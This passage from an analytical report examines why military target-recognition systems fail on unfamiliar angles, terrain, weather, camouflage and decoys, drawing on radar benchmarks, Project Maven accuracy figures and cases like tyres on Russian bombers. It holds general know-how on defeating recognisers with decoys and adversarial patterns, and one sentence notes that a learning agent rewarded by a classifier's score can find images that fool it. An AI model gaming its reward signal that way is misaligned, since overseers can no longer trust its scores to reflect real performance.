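where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $n$ is the total. With all 100 answers in one group, the error is |0.25 − 0.90| = 0.65. The paper's own subject is networks that classify strings of symbols. A standard network's error there rose from 0.0004 to 0.303 as the test strings moved further from the training strings, so the problem is not peculiar to images.

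Discarding identifications with low confidence helps only when right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. If all 100 have 90%, a threshold of 80% removes none of the errors, and a threshold of 95% removes the 25 right answers along with the 75 wrong ones. Simpson's figure might be an average that hides a difference between right and wrong answers, but that difference has a limit. Even if every right answer had 100% confidence, the wrong ones would have to average (90 − 25)/75, or about 87%, to bring the overall figure to 90%. If the wrong answers were all close to 87%, a threshold of 95% would remove them and keep every right answer. But operators couldn't know to set it there without checked answers from the new angle, and a threshold chosen on the old images might well be lower.

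The confidence stays high because it usually reflects only how likely each class on the system's list is relative to the others. If a strange image is a thousand times less likely than usual under every class, that factor appears in both the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule and cancels. An image that looks very little like a missile can still get 90% for "missile" if it looks even less like everything else on the list. Neural networks often end with a step called softmax, which has a similar effect because it makes the probabilities of the listed classes add up to 100%.

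Researchers have developed training methods that keep confidence closer to accuracy under distribution shift. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) filters out fine detail in images, on the theory that shifts mostly alter fine detail. That may not hold for a change from an oblique to a vertical view, which also alters the outline. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports lower calibration error than most other methods on artificially degraded photographs and unfamiliar sets of text questions, but did not test radar images or military targets. Even with perfect calibration, Simpson's program would not have found the missiles. It would have reported 25% confidence, and someone else would have had to identify them.

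### Rejecting what looks unfamiliar

An open-set recogniser names the classes it knows and rejects objects that belong to none of them, an option the system in Shaya's experiment lacked. Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, added a module for this to existing recognisers and outperformed many other open-set methods. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023) reports precise rejection of unknown MSTAR vehicles, even after a change of depression angle. However, its known and unknown vehicles come from the same collection, in which the ground around a vehicle can be enough to identify it. In use, as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) points out, the range of possible unknown objects is very large, and no set of held-out vehicles covers it.

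Results on ships show that how well a system detects an unknown class depends heavily on which class it is. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) used two collections of radar images and removed cargo ships, fishing boats and tankers from the training set, one type at a time. They checked whether the system was less sure about the removed type than about the others. Measures of doubt included low softmax confidence and the distance, in the network's internal features, between an image and the average of the nearest known class. The table gives the probability that a random unknown ship gets a higher doubt score than a random known one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

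| Removed type | Collection | Low confidence | Distance from known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | FUSARShip | 63% | 60% |
| Fishing | FUSARShip | 42% | 66% |
| Tanker | FUSARShip | 43% | 88% |
| Cargo | OpenSARShip | 46% | 58% |
| Fishing | OpenSARShip | 75% | 83% |
| Tanker | OpenSARShip | 58% | 48% |

In three of the six cases, the network tended to assign higher confidence to ships of a type missing from its training data than to ships of the types it was trained on, so no confidence threshold would have separated them well. Distance did better in most cases, but it failed on tankers in one collection after working best on tankers in the other. These figures overstate the performance a user could expect, because each is the best result from six networks, and a user would have to choose one before encountering the unknown ships.

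A missing vehicle in Shaya's experiment is a harder case than an unknown ship, because the training images do include the vehicle, but from another angle. Out-of-distribution detection addresses this more directly by testing whether an image differs from the training images for any reason. However, the network may still classify a different image correctly.

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues from US Navy and Air Force laboratories measured how often the two coincide. They trained networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicles at depression angles of about 14° to 16°, with heavy random noise added. Their detector flagged an image if the distance between its features and those of the nearest training image exceeded a threshold, which was set so that about 99% of the training images fell within it.

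The detector flagged 82% to 96% of the real images from 30°, depending on which of four networks it was attached to. The networks' accuracy on those images ranged from 26% to 81%, and the network with the most flags was also the most accurate. These percentages are rough because only 114 images of two vehicle types were available at that angle. But the 1,345 simulated images without added noise gave a similar result. The detector flagged 48% to 92% of them, and the networks still got 91% to 99% right.

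The flags were of some use. On real images taken from roughly the training angles, the weakest network was right on 76% of unflagged images and 52% of flagged ones. Discarding the flagged images would have raised its accuracy from 69% to 76%, but would also have removed 212 correct identifications.

### Supplying the missing images

If the library lacks steep views, designers can simulate them. Simulated images have become good enough to train a recogniser by themselves. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* reports 87% accuracy on the real MSTAR images for a recogniser trained only on images simulated from vehicle models downloaded from the internet. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) reached almost 88% by mixing images from two simulators, hoping that the simulators' errors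 would partly offset each other.

The result depends on details that have little to do with the vehicle. Accuracy on MSTAR was 78% when the simulation left out echoes that bounce between vehicle and ground, 79% when it included them with perfectly flat ground, and between 82% and 86% with various rough grounds. The simulated images were at viewing angles of 16° to 18° and the real ones at 15°, so these experiments do not show how well simulation fills a gap of 30° or 45°. Camus and colleagues describe an earlier method whose accuracy fell from almost 95%, on simulated images carefully matched to the real vehicles, to 66% in a slightly less favourable test.

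Simulation could also recreate the partial-library effect. Suppose designers add simulated 60° images only for the ten missing vehicles. Every real training image at that angle still shows one of the other 30, so the system may learn to associate real images with those 30 and keep misidentifying real images of the missing ten. Nobody has tested this, but networks can pick up the difference between simulated and real images. Inkawhich (2025), in *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, found that a large vision model trained on web photographs grouped radar images by whether they were simulated or real instead of by vehicle. Using only simulated images for all 40 vehicles at that angle would remove the cue, but would require giving up the real images of the 30.

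Real images without labels are another possible source. Inkawhich, at the Air Force Research Laboratory, tested several large models on ATRNet-STAR, using labelled images from 15° and test images from the three steeper angles. The best model trained on web photographs, with almost seven billion adjustable numbers, scored 13%. A much smaller model with further training on unlabelled radar images scored 27%, and adding unlabelled ATRNet-STAR images from all four angles raised this to 58%. However, the added images were a random 70% of the benchmark, so they probably included most of the test images. An air force preparing for an unfamiliar angle would not have pictures of the specific vehicles it was about to encounter.

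### Deferring to an analyst

Unlike the cues in a photograph, the depression angle is known, because the aircraft records it. Shaya therefore proposes a rule that doesn't require a better network. For each vehicle the image might show, the system finds the library angle closest to the recorded one, and passes the image to an analyst if the gap is large.

The check has to cover each vehicle the image might show, not only the one the network names. In the incomplete library at 60°, the network gave 89.5% of the images of missing vehicles the name of a vehicle with images at exactly that angle. The gap for the named vehicle is zero in these cases, so checking that vehicle alone would miss all these errors.

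Checking every candidate catches these errors, but if any of the ten missing vehicles could be present, the system must defer every image from 60°, including those of the 30 vehicles it recognises 69% of the time. Local knowledge can shorten the list of candidates, for example if no vehicle of a missing type operates in the area. Using the network's second and third choices to shorten it works poorly, because the angle cue pushes the missing vehicles down the ranking.

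Shaya did not test the rule, and the experiments do not show how large a gap is too large. The benchmark has no angles closer together than 15°, and even at that gap accuracy ranged from 37% to 73%. The rule also cannot help with a vehicle that is not on any list.

Judging from Simpson's description, the rule would have worked on his missiles. The testers knew that the new sensor looked almost straight down and that the training images had not been taken from that angle. The rule would have sent all the new images to an analyst, so the program would have made no confident errors, but it would have made no identifications either.

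## Project Maven: new terrain, weather and damaged vehicles

Project Maven is the Pentagon's best-known effort to find objects automatically in drone and satellite images. US forces have used its recognisers in Somalia, Afghanistan, the Philippines and Ukraine. The published accuracy figures drop sharply where the ground, weather or vehicles differed from those in the training images. Most come from one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who wrote a long article on Maven in 2024 and a book, *Project Maven*, in 2026. The figures are much rougher than Shaya's laboratory measurements, but they are for recognisers that soldiers relied on in war.

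### A recogniser for drone video

By 2017, US drones were recording far more video than people could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes one case in which five people watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. In April 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work approved a project to have machines do part of this work. The Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War* describes the project's initial objective as automating the processing and distribution of the video. But according to Manson's book excerpt *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, the project's chief, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to find targets.

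The team attracted some of the top talent in AI, most of which worked outside the traditional defence industry, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported. Companies supplied the learning software, and people labelled objects in the example images by hand. According to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*, the first training collection had 150,000 labelled images by December 2017 and was expected to reach a million a month later. A single recogniser might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to The Economist's review of the book, *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026).

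Accurate labels were hard to get. Manson told The Wire China that the team first used volunteers from the armed services, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial labelling companies did better, though not all of them. The team also could not make several years of stored video work with current systems.

The first recognisers went to Somalia at the end of 2017. They processed each video frame separately, so the marker on an object flickered when they recognised it in one frame and missed it in the next. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that this distracted the analysts, who soon stopped using the software. The Economist's review adds that the software labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan the next year, trees as people and rocks as buildings. A Maven contractor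 later persuaded the analysts in Somalia to try the software again, and they found it sometimes useful. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports from the book that more than half of its detections were still wrong.

### From a detection to a target

Cukor wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a dot and get the coordinates of a target. The data company Palantir built most of it, and it became the Maven Smart System. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed and used it. The system collects data from many sensors, runs image recognisers on some of it and highlights images for an analyst to review. If the analyst proposes a target, the software passes the proposal up the chain of command for approval, then to a unit that can fire, and finally back to analysts who assess the damage.

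Image recognition is only one part of Maven. Manson told Bateman that the system takes in about 179 data feeds, including intercepted signals and public sources. By September 2026, it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other military data systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Maven also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. Manson said these do not find targets in images but speed up the steps that follow. Air Force Times reports that Claude helps rank targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes.

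A mistaken strike may therefore have a cause other than image recognition. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. According to Air Force Times, people briefed on the preliminary findings said the military had taken the coordinates from outdated records that did not show the school.

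An official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. These figures measure the system's speed and are not evidence of whether the recognisers identified targets correctly.

### Accuracy by place and weather

The best-known accuracy figures come from Manson's 2024 Bloomberg article. As York (2024) relays them in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, but Maven's accuracy dropped to 30% in snow. Air Force Times puts Maven's accuracy below 30% in bad weather and poor visibility generally. The table adds the figures from the book and from Manson's interviews.

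| Conditions | Reported result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, first deployments | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *The AI that transformed American warfare* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | *The AI that transformed American warfare*; The Wire China |
| Ukraine, 2022, before retraining | Detection scores of 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
| Tanks, figures published in 2024 | About 60% | York |
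| Tanks in snow, figures published in 2024 | 30% or somewhat lower | York; Air Force Times |

The rows do not all measure the same thing. The Somali figure is the share of detections that were false, while the 60% seems to be the share of tanks that the system recognised. A "success rate" could be based on either kind of measure. None of these accounts gives the number of images or the threshold for reporting a detection. A more lenient threshold would have increased both the share of tanks recognised and the share of detections that were false. The drop from 70% to 30% is more informative than either number alone, because both come from the same passage of the review and probably use the same measure.

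The review attributes this drop to the background: people walked in front of dusty yellow ground in Afghanistan and thick green jungle in the Philippines. But Manson told The Wire China that the objects were different too, so the jungle may be responsible for only part of the drop. The jungle could have contributed in two ways. The recognisers may have learned to use yellow ground as a cue, which adding jungle images to the training set could correct. Or people may be harder to make out among leaves, in which case new training images would help less. Testing the recognisers on Afghan figures pasted onto jungle, and on Philippine figures pasted onto sand, would have helped to separate these explanations. In Shaya's radar tests, hiding the background recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost in new scenes, which also suggests that the background may not explain the whole drop.

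In Ukraine, the terrain, the snow and the Russian tanks were all new to the recognisers. The recognisers also could not tell tanks that had lost their turrets from intact ones, Manson told The Wire China, so they could not be used to assess battle damage.

More pictures of wrecks would not solve this problem until someone decided how to label them, and different users need different labels. An officer looking for targets wants the recogniser to ignore a wreck, because firing at it wastes a missile, while an analyst counting losses wants the wreck found and reported as destroyed. If every tank in the training images is intact, "tracked hull" and "tracked hull with a turret" fit the labels equally well. A recogniser that learned the first rule would report wrecks as live tanks. One that learned the second would leave wrecks that had lost their turrets out of the damage count, and would also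 miss an intact tank whose turret was under a tree. Labelling the training images "tank" does not settle which rule the users need.

### The comparison with human analysts

The 84% for soldiers makes Maven look clearly worse than a person, at least at identifying a tank in a given image, but how much worse is uncertain. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its recognisers partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Neither York nor Air Force Times gives a human score to compare with Maven's 30% in snow, and analysts presumably find snow-covered tanks harder to identify too.

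The team also objected that the comparison left out scale, since software can search areas that no group of analysts could cover. A small calculation shows when this matters. Suppose analysts recognise a share $a$ of the tanks in the images they examine, and have time to examine a share $q$ of all the images. The software searches all the images and detects a share $r$ of the tanks, and the analysts then check every detection. The shares of all tanks found are

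$$\text{analysts alone}=q\,a\qquad\qquad \text{software, then analysts}=r\,a$$

The analysts' accuracy cancels out of the comparison. At $r=0.6$, the software helps if the analysts could have examined less than 60% of the images without it. In snow, at $r=0.3$, it helps if they could have examined less than 30%. When most of the video would otherwise go unwatched, even a poor recogniser can find tanks that people would have missed.

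This calculation favours the software. It assumes that tanks are spread evenly over the images, although good analysts look first where they expect to find them, and that analysts have time to check every detection. According to The Economist's review, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. Suppose an area of 100 square kilometres holds 50 tanks, and all the incorrect detections are labelled "tank". If the software found 60% of the tanks, it would flag 30 real tanks and 1,000 other things, so only about 3% of its detections would be right. An analyst who spent five seconds on each would need almost an hour and a half, though that may still be quicker than searching the whole area by eye.

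### Retraining for each theatre

Maven has adapted to new conditions by collecting new images, labelling them and retraining its recognisers. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Americans moved satellites to cover the area and photographed the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. They sent the images to the companies that supplied the recognisers, including Microsoft and Amazon, and asked for better versions. Manson told Bateman that some retraining took only a night. The whole recovery took longer. Kraus writes that by May, after some early technical difficulties, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians.

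Manson told The Wire China that the detection scores of 10% to 30% "started to come back up", but didn't say how far. If the 60% from the 2024 article used a similar measure, retraining had at least doubled those scores. But that article gave a figure of about 30% for snow, two years after the team first encountered snow in Ukraine. Either retraining had done little to improve detection in snow, or the figure was already out of date when Bloomberg published it.

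Outside emergencies, the 18th Airborne Corps worked with developers in 90-day cycles, each tied to a military exercise. Probasco reports that soldiers once noticed a recogniser getting worse as the weather changed, and that the developers improved it across different kinds of weather. This somewhat supports Branwen's argument that errors from biased training data tend to correct themselves, but the correction depended on soldiers who noticed the errors and had direct access to the developers. Errors are easier to notice in an exercise than in war, because the organisers know where the practice targets are.

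*Sensing the Threat*, a 2026 paper by Shelby Pierson, argues that such retraining should be routine. Pierson was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over much of Maven. Pierson calls the technology mature and mostly blames institutions for its limited use, but warns that recognisers trained on a fixed collection can quickly become obsolete as enemies modify their equipment. This is especially true of recognisers that must tell apart similar tanks, such as the T-72 and the T-90. Secrecy rules often keep developers from the images they need for retraining, and approval rules allow only the version of a recogniser that officials tested. Pierson wants approvals to cover continued retraining, and wants shared facilities for labelling and testing that include difficult cases and images without targets.

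The approval rules serve a purpose, because the test results for one version may not hold for the next. A recogniser that developers retrain overnight on snow may do worse on mud, and someone has to check before soldiers use it. Each theatre therefore needs a current set of test images as much as it needs training images. *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025* (Albon, 2025) reports that in March 2025, eight years after Maven began, NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, still wanted a standard government framework for evaluating the risks of AI models, and more money for labelling and computing power.

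Pierson also expects foundation models to generalise to new conditions with fewer labelled images. Inkawhich's radar tests only partly support this. The best result came from a model that had also trained on unlabelled images from the new viewing angles, so fewer labels may be enough, but someone still had to collect images from those angles.

Collecting example images only after a war begins leaves the recognisers weakest in its opening days. To prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, the Pentagon therefore began a large effort in 2023 to gather images of Chinese vessels. By the summer of 2025, officials could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a recogniser that identified a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be". A drop of spray on the lens could interrupt ship tracking on small boats with a single camera. Images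 taken only through clean lenses would not prepare a recogniser for this, even if the collection were huge.

### Useful despite the errors

Maven's defenders can cite cases in which it detected people whom analysts missed or were slower to spot. During a live raid in Somalia, it marked someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the analysts had noticed. On another occasion, an analyst spotted a shepherd walking into view as US forces were about to launch a drone strike. According to The Economist's review, the analyst took 40 seconds to notice the shepherd, whereas Maven took less than a second when the team later ran it on the same video. These cases show that the software can help analysts spot people, but they are single incidents, remembered because the software did well, and do not show how often it missed someone in plain view.

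Results from whole operations are broader evidence, but they are harder to attribute to image recognition. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people and the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Easier access to satellite data and less manual paperwork probably account for much of this gain. In Ukraine, according to Kraus, the corps passed on 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day. That is a large number for a system with such modest accuracy, but Kraus does not say how many of the 267 were real or how many the Ukrainians hit.

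Ukrainian developers, who build recognition into their own drones, are also cautious about its accuracy. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets", because the rest are camouflaged. This is his estimate for Ukrainian drones, not a test result or a figure for Maven. He still considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. At Aero Center and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times, a human operator makes the final decision to strike.

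US officers also make the final decision, but the software has taken over some earlier decisions. Manson told Hendrix that people originally acted at six points in the decision cycle. With the Maven Smart System, computers replaced them at three of these points, and people only supervised at a fourth. One officer in the book describes agreeing with the software's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

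The Army hopes that its units will eventually make 1,000 decisions about targets in an hour. If 20 people split these decisions equally, with one person making each, they would have 72 seconds per decision. That is enough time to reject a cloud labelled as a school bus, but perhaps not to tell whether a snow-covered tank still has its turret. If the software detected 30% of tanks in snow, someone who checked only its detections would also miss the other 70%.

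## Camouflage and decoys: opponents who exploit the examples

An army can camouflage a real target so that it looks unlike the example images and an enemy's target recogniser misses it. It can also deploy decoys, worthless objects that look like the examples and trigger false alarms. Snow lowered Maven's accuracy without anyone planning it, but an opponent can search for the change in appearance that lowers accuracy most.

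A recogniser trained on example images is vulnerable to both camouflage and decoys because it responds only to the cues it has learned. Hiding a tank from every possible observer is hard, but if the recogniser relies on the outline of the turret, a few branches may be enough to hide the tank from it, and a decoy needs little more than that outline. The opponent also owns the tanks in the pictures, so it can repaint them after the designers have photographed them and trained the system.

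A hand-written rule has the same weakness if it depends on appearance. Learning from examples makes the weakness worse because the designers often don't know which cues their system uses, so they can't tell which ones an opponent could cheaply imitate. The opponent doesn't know either, but it can try different camouflage and decoys and see what gets hit.

Most measurements of these attacks come from human aircrews and laboratory networks. Nobody has published a measurement of the effect for the best-known recent cases, tyres on bombers and stripes on lorries.

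### Trials against aircrews

The US Army's 1999 manual *FM 20-3 Camouflage, Concealment and Decoys* lists five techniques: hiding a target, blending it into the background, disguising it as something else, disrupting its regular outline, and setting out decoys. According to the manual, nobody had scientifically measured how well these techniques worked until shortly before it was published, and the US military had been slow to accept them.

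A joint test by the armed services, completed in 1995, measured how well the techniques worked. US attack aircraft flew controlled sorties against several classes of target in desert, temperate and subarctic terrain, before and after troops had applied the techniques. According to the manual, the techniques "greatly reduced correct target attacks", particularly when they included decoys. Aircrews also aimed less accurately, and each of the five techniques improved the targets' chances of survival to some degree.

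The manual gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. The test measured how well the techniques fooled people, not recognisers. Robitaille (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation of European land forces, credits the result to several studies from the 1980s and 1990s. However, the sentence quoted in support comes from the manual's account of this one test. Robitaille's only earlier example is a 1987 NATO exercise in which a decoy built to fool several kinds of sensor misled a helicopter pilot from 200 metres away.

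Much of the manual's advice on decoys also applies to machines. A decoy should be recognisable in the same ways as the real target, "only more so". Copying every property of a large target is difficult, so builders should concentrate on the part of the spectrum where the real one is easiest to find. For radar, they can use corner reflectors, metal plates set at right angles that send a strong echo straight back.

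A decoy's location matters as much as its realism. An enemy who recognises a decoy will search harder nearby, because decoys usually stand near the real targets. The manual's example of a badly placed decoy is a tank in the middle of a lake. In Shaya's tests, hiding the background improved the networks' performance in new scenes, but it would also hide the lake, and with it the evidence that the tank is a decoy.

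### Kosovo and the disputed counts

In 1999, NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslav forces for 79 days. According to The Independent, the Serbs protected one bridge by building another out of plastic sheeting 300 metres away, which pilots "destroyed" many times. They also made tanks from black logs and old lorry wheels. Other decoys were less well placed. Robitaille mentions dummy bridges in places without roads.

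How much NATO actually destroyed became a matter of dispute. In May 2000, the magazine Newsweek published figures from what it described as a suppressed US Air Force report. The Irish Times' *Report claims NATO lost war in Kosovo* relays them:

| | Claimed | Verifiably destroyed, according to Newsweek |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 120 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 220 | 18 |
| Artillery pieces | 450 | 20 |

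The same report could verify only 58 of 744 "confirmed" strikes, according to The Independent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* gives the Air Force side's reply that Newsweek had a working draft of one part of a larger study and that nobody had suppressed a report.

NATO had published its own review in 1999. A team of 35 experts visited 429 locations and examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. The Independent reported the results at the time:

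| Finding | Strikes |
|---|---|
| Destroyed vehicle confirmed on site | 26 |
| Hit supported by several sources | 67 |
| Duplicate report of another hit | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

Newsweek's count of 14 tanks and NATO's count of 26 wrecks are closer than they look, because NATO's figure includes self-propelled guns. Much of the dispute is over the 67 hits for which NATO had other evidence but no wreck. NATO argued that the Serbs had towed many damaged vehicles away to repair them or strip them for parts. This is plausible, but it means nobody could check most of the claimed hits on the ground.

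Decoys account for 5% of the strikes in NATO's review, about half the share of duplicate reports. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, the share would be 38%. On NATO's figures, decoys fooled some pilots but were only one of several reasons for the inflated claims. An Associated Press report carried by CBS News (1999) also attributes NATO's downward revision to both decoys and repeated hits on the same targets. The Newsweek figures are consistent with many more decoy hits, but a missing wreck does not show that the pilot hit a decoy.

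### Ten targets among forty decoys

A small calculation shows what decoys can do to a recogniser that works well otherwise. Suppose that ten real missile launchers and 40 decoys stand in an area, and that the recogniser accepts 90% of the launchers and 60% of the decoys. With $R$ real targets, $D$ decoys and acceptance rates $a$ and $b$, the share of accepted objects that are real is

$$\frac{Ra}{Ra+Db}=\frac{10\times 0.9}{10\times 0.9+40\times 0.6}=\frac{9}{33}\approx 27\%$$

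An army that fired at everything the recogniser accepted would fire at nine launchers and 24 decoys. If it had only ten missiles and chose among the 33 accepted objects at random, it would fire at an average of 2.7 launchers, whereas without the decoys it could have fired at nine.

A test without decoys would not reveal this. If the 40 other objects were ordinary lorries and the recogniser accepted 1% of them, it would raise 0.4 false alarms on average, and about 96% of the objects it accepted would be real targets. The recogniser and its detection rate are the same with or without decoys, so the difference comes entirely from what the opponent put in the field.

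Whether decoys are worth their cost depends on the weapons they attract. Robitaille cites prices of €30,000 to €150,000 for conventional decoys, which is little compared with the price of a cruise missile. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* puts the price of small attack drones at $600 to $1,000 each. A manufactured decoy costs far more than one of these drones, though it may still save a real launcher. Decoys made from logs and old wheels are cheap enough to use against both missiles and drones.

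### Tyres on bombers

In late August 2023, satellite images showed odd coverings on Russian bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 480 kilometres from Ukraine. Clearer images revealed tyres on at least five Tu-95 and three Tu-160 bombers. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* infers from the timing that the tyres were meant to counter Ukraine's Neptune missile. Ukraine had just begun to use a version that could hit targets on land, and no tyres had appeared when drones attacked the base earlier. The missile flies to a set position by satellite navigation, then looks for an infrared image that matches a stored picture.

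Tyres could work against such a missile by lowering the correlation score described earlier for scene matching. In a simple example, a strip of eight pixels crosses a wing that is warmer than the tarmac, and the missile needs a score of at least 0.8 to attack.

| What the seeker records | Pixels | Correlation with the stored strip |
|---|---|---|
| The stored image of the wing | 2 2 8 8 8 8 2 2 | 1.00 |
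| The wing with tyres over half of it | 2 2 8 2 8 2 2 2 | 0.58 |
| A fainter wing shape painted on the tarmac | 3 3 5 5 5 5 3 3 | 1.00 |

The missile would reject the real bomber and accept the painting, because overall contrast does not affect the score. Russia has painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024). A real seeker compares many more pixels, and paint may not reproduce a bomber's heat, so the example shows only that the method could work.

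The 2024 article presents a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation of the tyres' purpose. Moore said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Moore was speaking from knowledge of recognisers, but gave no test results and did not describe a missile that had failed to find its target. The Russian motive remains an inference, though a good one. The tyres also have drawbacks for the Russians, because crews must take them off before every flight and the tyres would feed any fire.

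### The drone raid of June 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched drones from lorries parked near several Russian air bases and said it had hit 41 aircraft. Analysts at the defence publisher Janes compared the released footage with satellite images, and Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) lists 12 aircraft as destroyed, two as damaged and eight as possibly damaged.

Philp and Parfitt reported in *Inside Operation Spider's Web* (The Times, 2025) that Ukrainian intelligence had trained targeting algorithms on nine retired bombers in a museum at Poltava. The bombers would have been convenient examples because Ukraine could photograph the right types of aircraft from any angle. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS says only that such training is likely, and Horowitz, in *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future of Drone Warfare*, attributes the claim to "reports". The Security Service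 of Ukraine's official statement, *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'*, describes a combination of AI and manual control but does not mention a museum. It adds that some drones used AI to follow a planned route after losing their signal.

Even if the museum story is true, it doesn't show that a recogniser guided any of the hits. Forces News' *Op Spiderweb* cites a Wall Street Journal investigation reporting that experienced pilots flew the drones remotely after studying plans that marked the aircraft's weak spots. Janes also thinks people probably took manual control near the targets, and Bondar found no public confirmation that any drone had made an AI-assisted strike on its own.

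The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) identifies Tu-95s with tyres on their wings and a tyre-covered A-50 radar plane among the aircraft that the drones targeted. A pilot watching the video could evidently still recognise a bomber under tyres. A missile that compares infrared images might not, but the footage is no evidence either way. Ukraine could also have laid tyres on the wings of its museum bomber and photographed it again, though none of these accounts mentions that anyone did.

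### Striped lorries

In late May 2026, Russian bloggers began posting pictures of army lorries with vivid white patterns over their green paint. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get Dazzle Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* describes two designs, one of roughly straight zebra stripes and another of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both extend over the wheels and resemble the "dazzle" paint that navies used on ships in the First World War.

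The evidence of purpose is somewhat better for the zebra stripes than for the tyres. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article, quotes a Russian military blogger who called the stripes an attempt to confuse drones' guidance systems. James Patton Rogers, who studies drone warfare at Cornell University, told France 24 that the aim was almost certainly to complicate drone targeting.

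Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, explains the expected effect in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). The paint should push the lorries "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the images on which the recogniser was trained. Snow or a new viewing angle can cause the same kind of change, but the Russians made this one deliberately. This is an expert's expectation, and measuring the effect would require running one recogniser on striped and plain lorries of the same type, from the same distances and angles, and comparing the detection rates.

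The effect must also depend on what the drone uses recognition for. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) described drones that could lock on to an image of a target and follow it but still relied on people to tell targets apart. If a person selects the lorry, the drone's software doesn't have to recognise it as one. The stripes would then have to disrupt the tracking, and a bold pattern might make tracking easier. A drone that searches for lorries by itself is more vulnerable to the stripes. People still fly the battlefield drones remotely, according to the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), but the laboratory expects AI to take over more of the work.

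### Patterns calculated against a network

The Russian painters presumably chose their stripes by judgement. With access to a network, an opponent can instead calculate a pattern that lowers its score. Researchers call the result an adversarial pattern. In general terms, they look for

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta\in D}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s\big(x_i\oplus\delta\big)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are images of the target in different views, $x_i\oplus\delta$ is the image with pattern $\delta$ on the target, $s$ is the network's score for "target present", and $D$ is the set of patterns that someone could print or paint. Unlike training, this calculation keeps the network fixed and changes the images to defeat it. Maximising the score instead of minimising it would give a pattern for a decoy. A learning agent rewarded with a classifier's score can find such images without any human opponent.

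Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, applied adversarial patches to large military assets such as aircraft. They found that a patch covering a small part of an object could hide all of it from a detector, whereas a camouflage net would have to cover nearly the whole object. Du, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, placed printed patterns on or next to real cars and considerably reduced a detector's success on images from above. They also stressed that lighting, weather and distance make the attack harder outdoors than on a computer.

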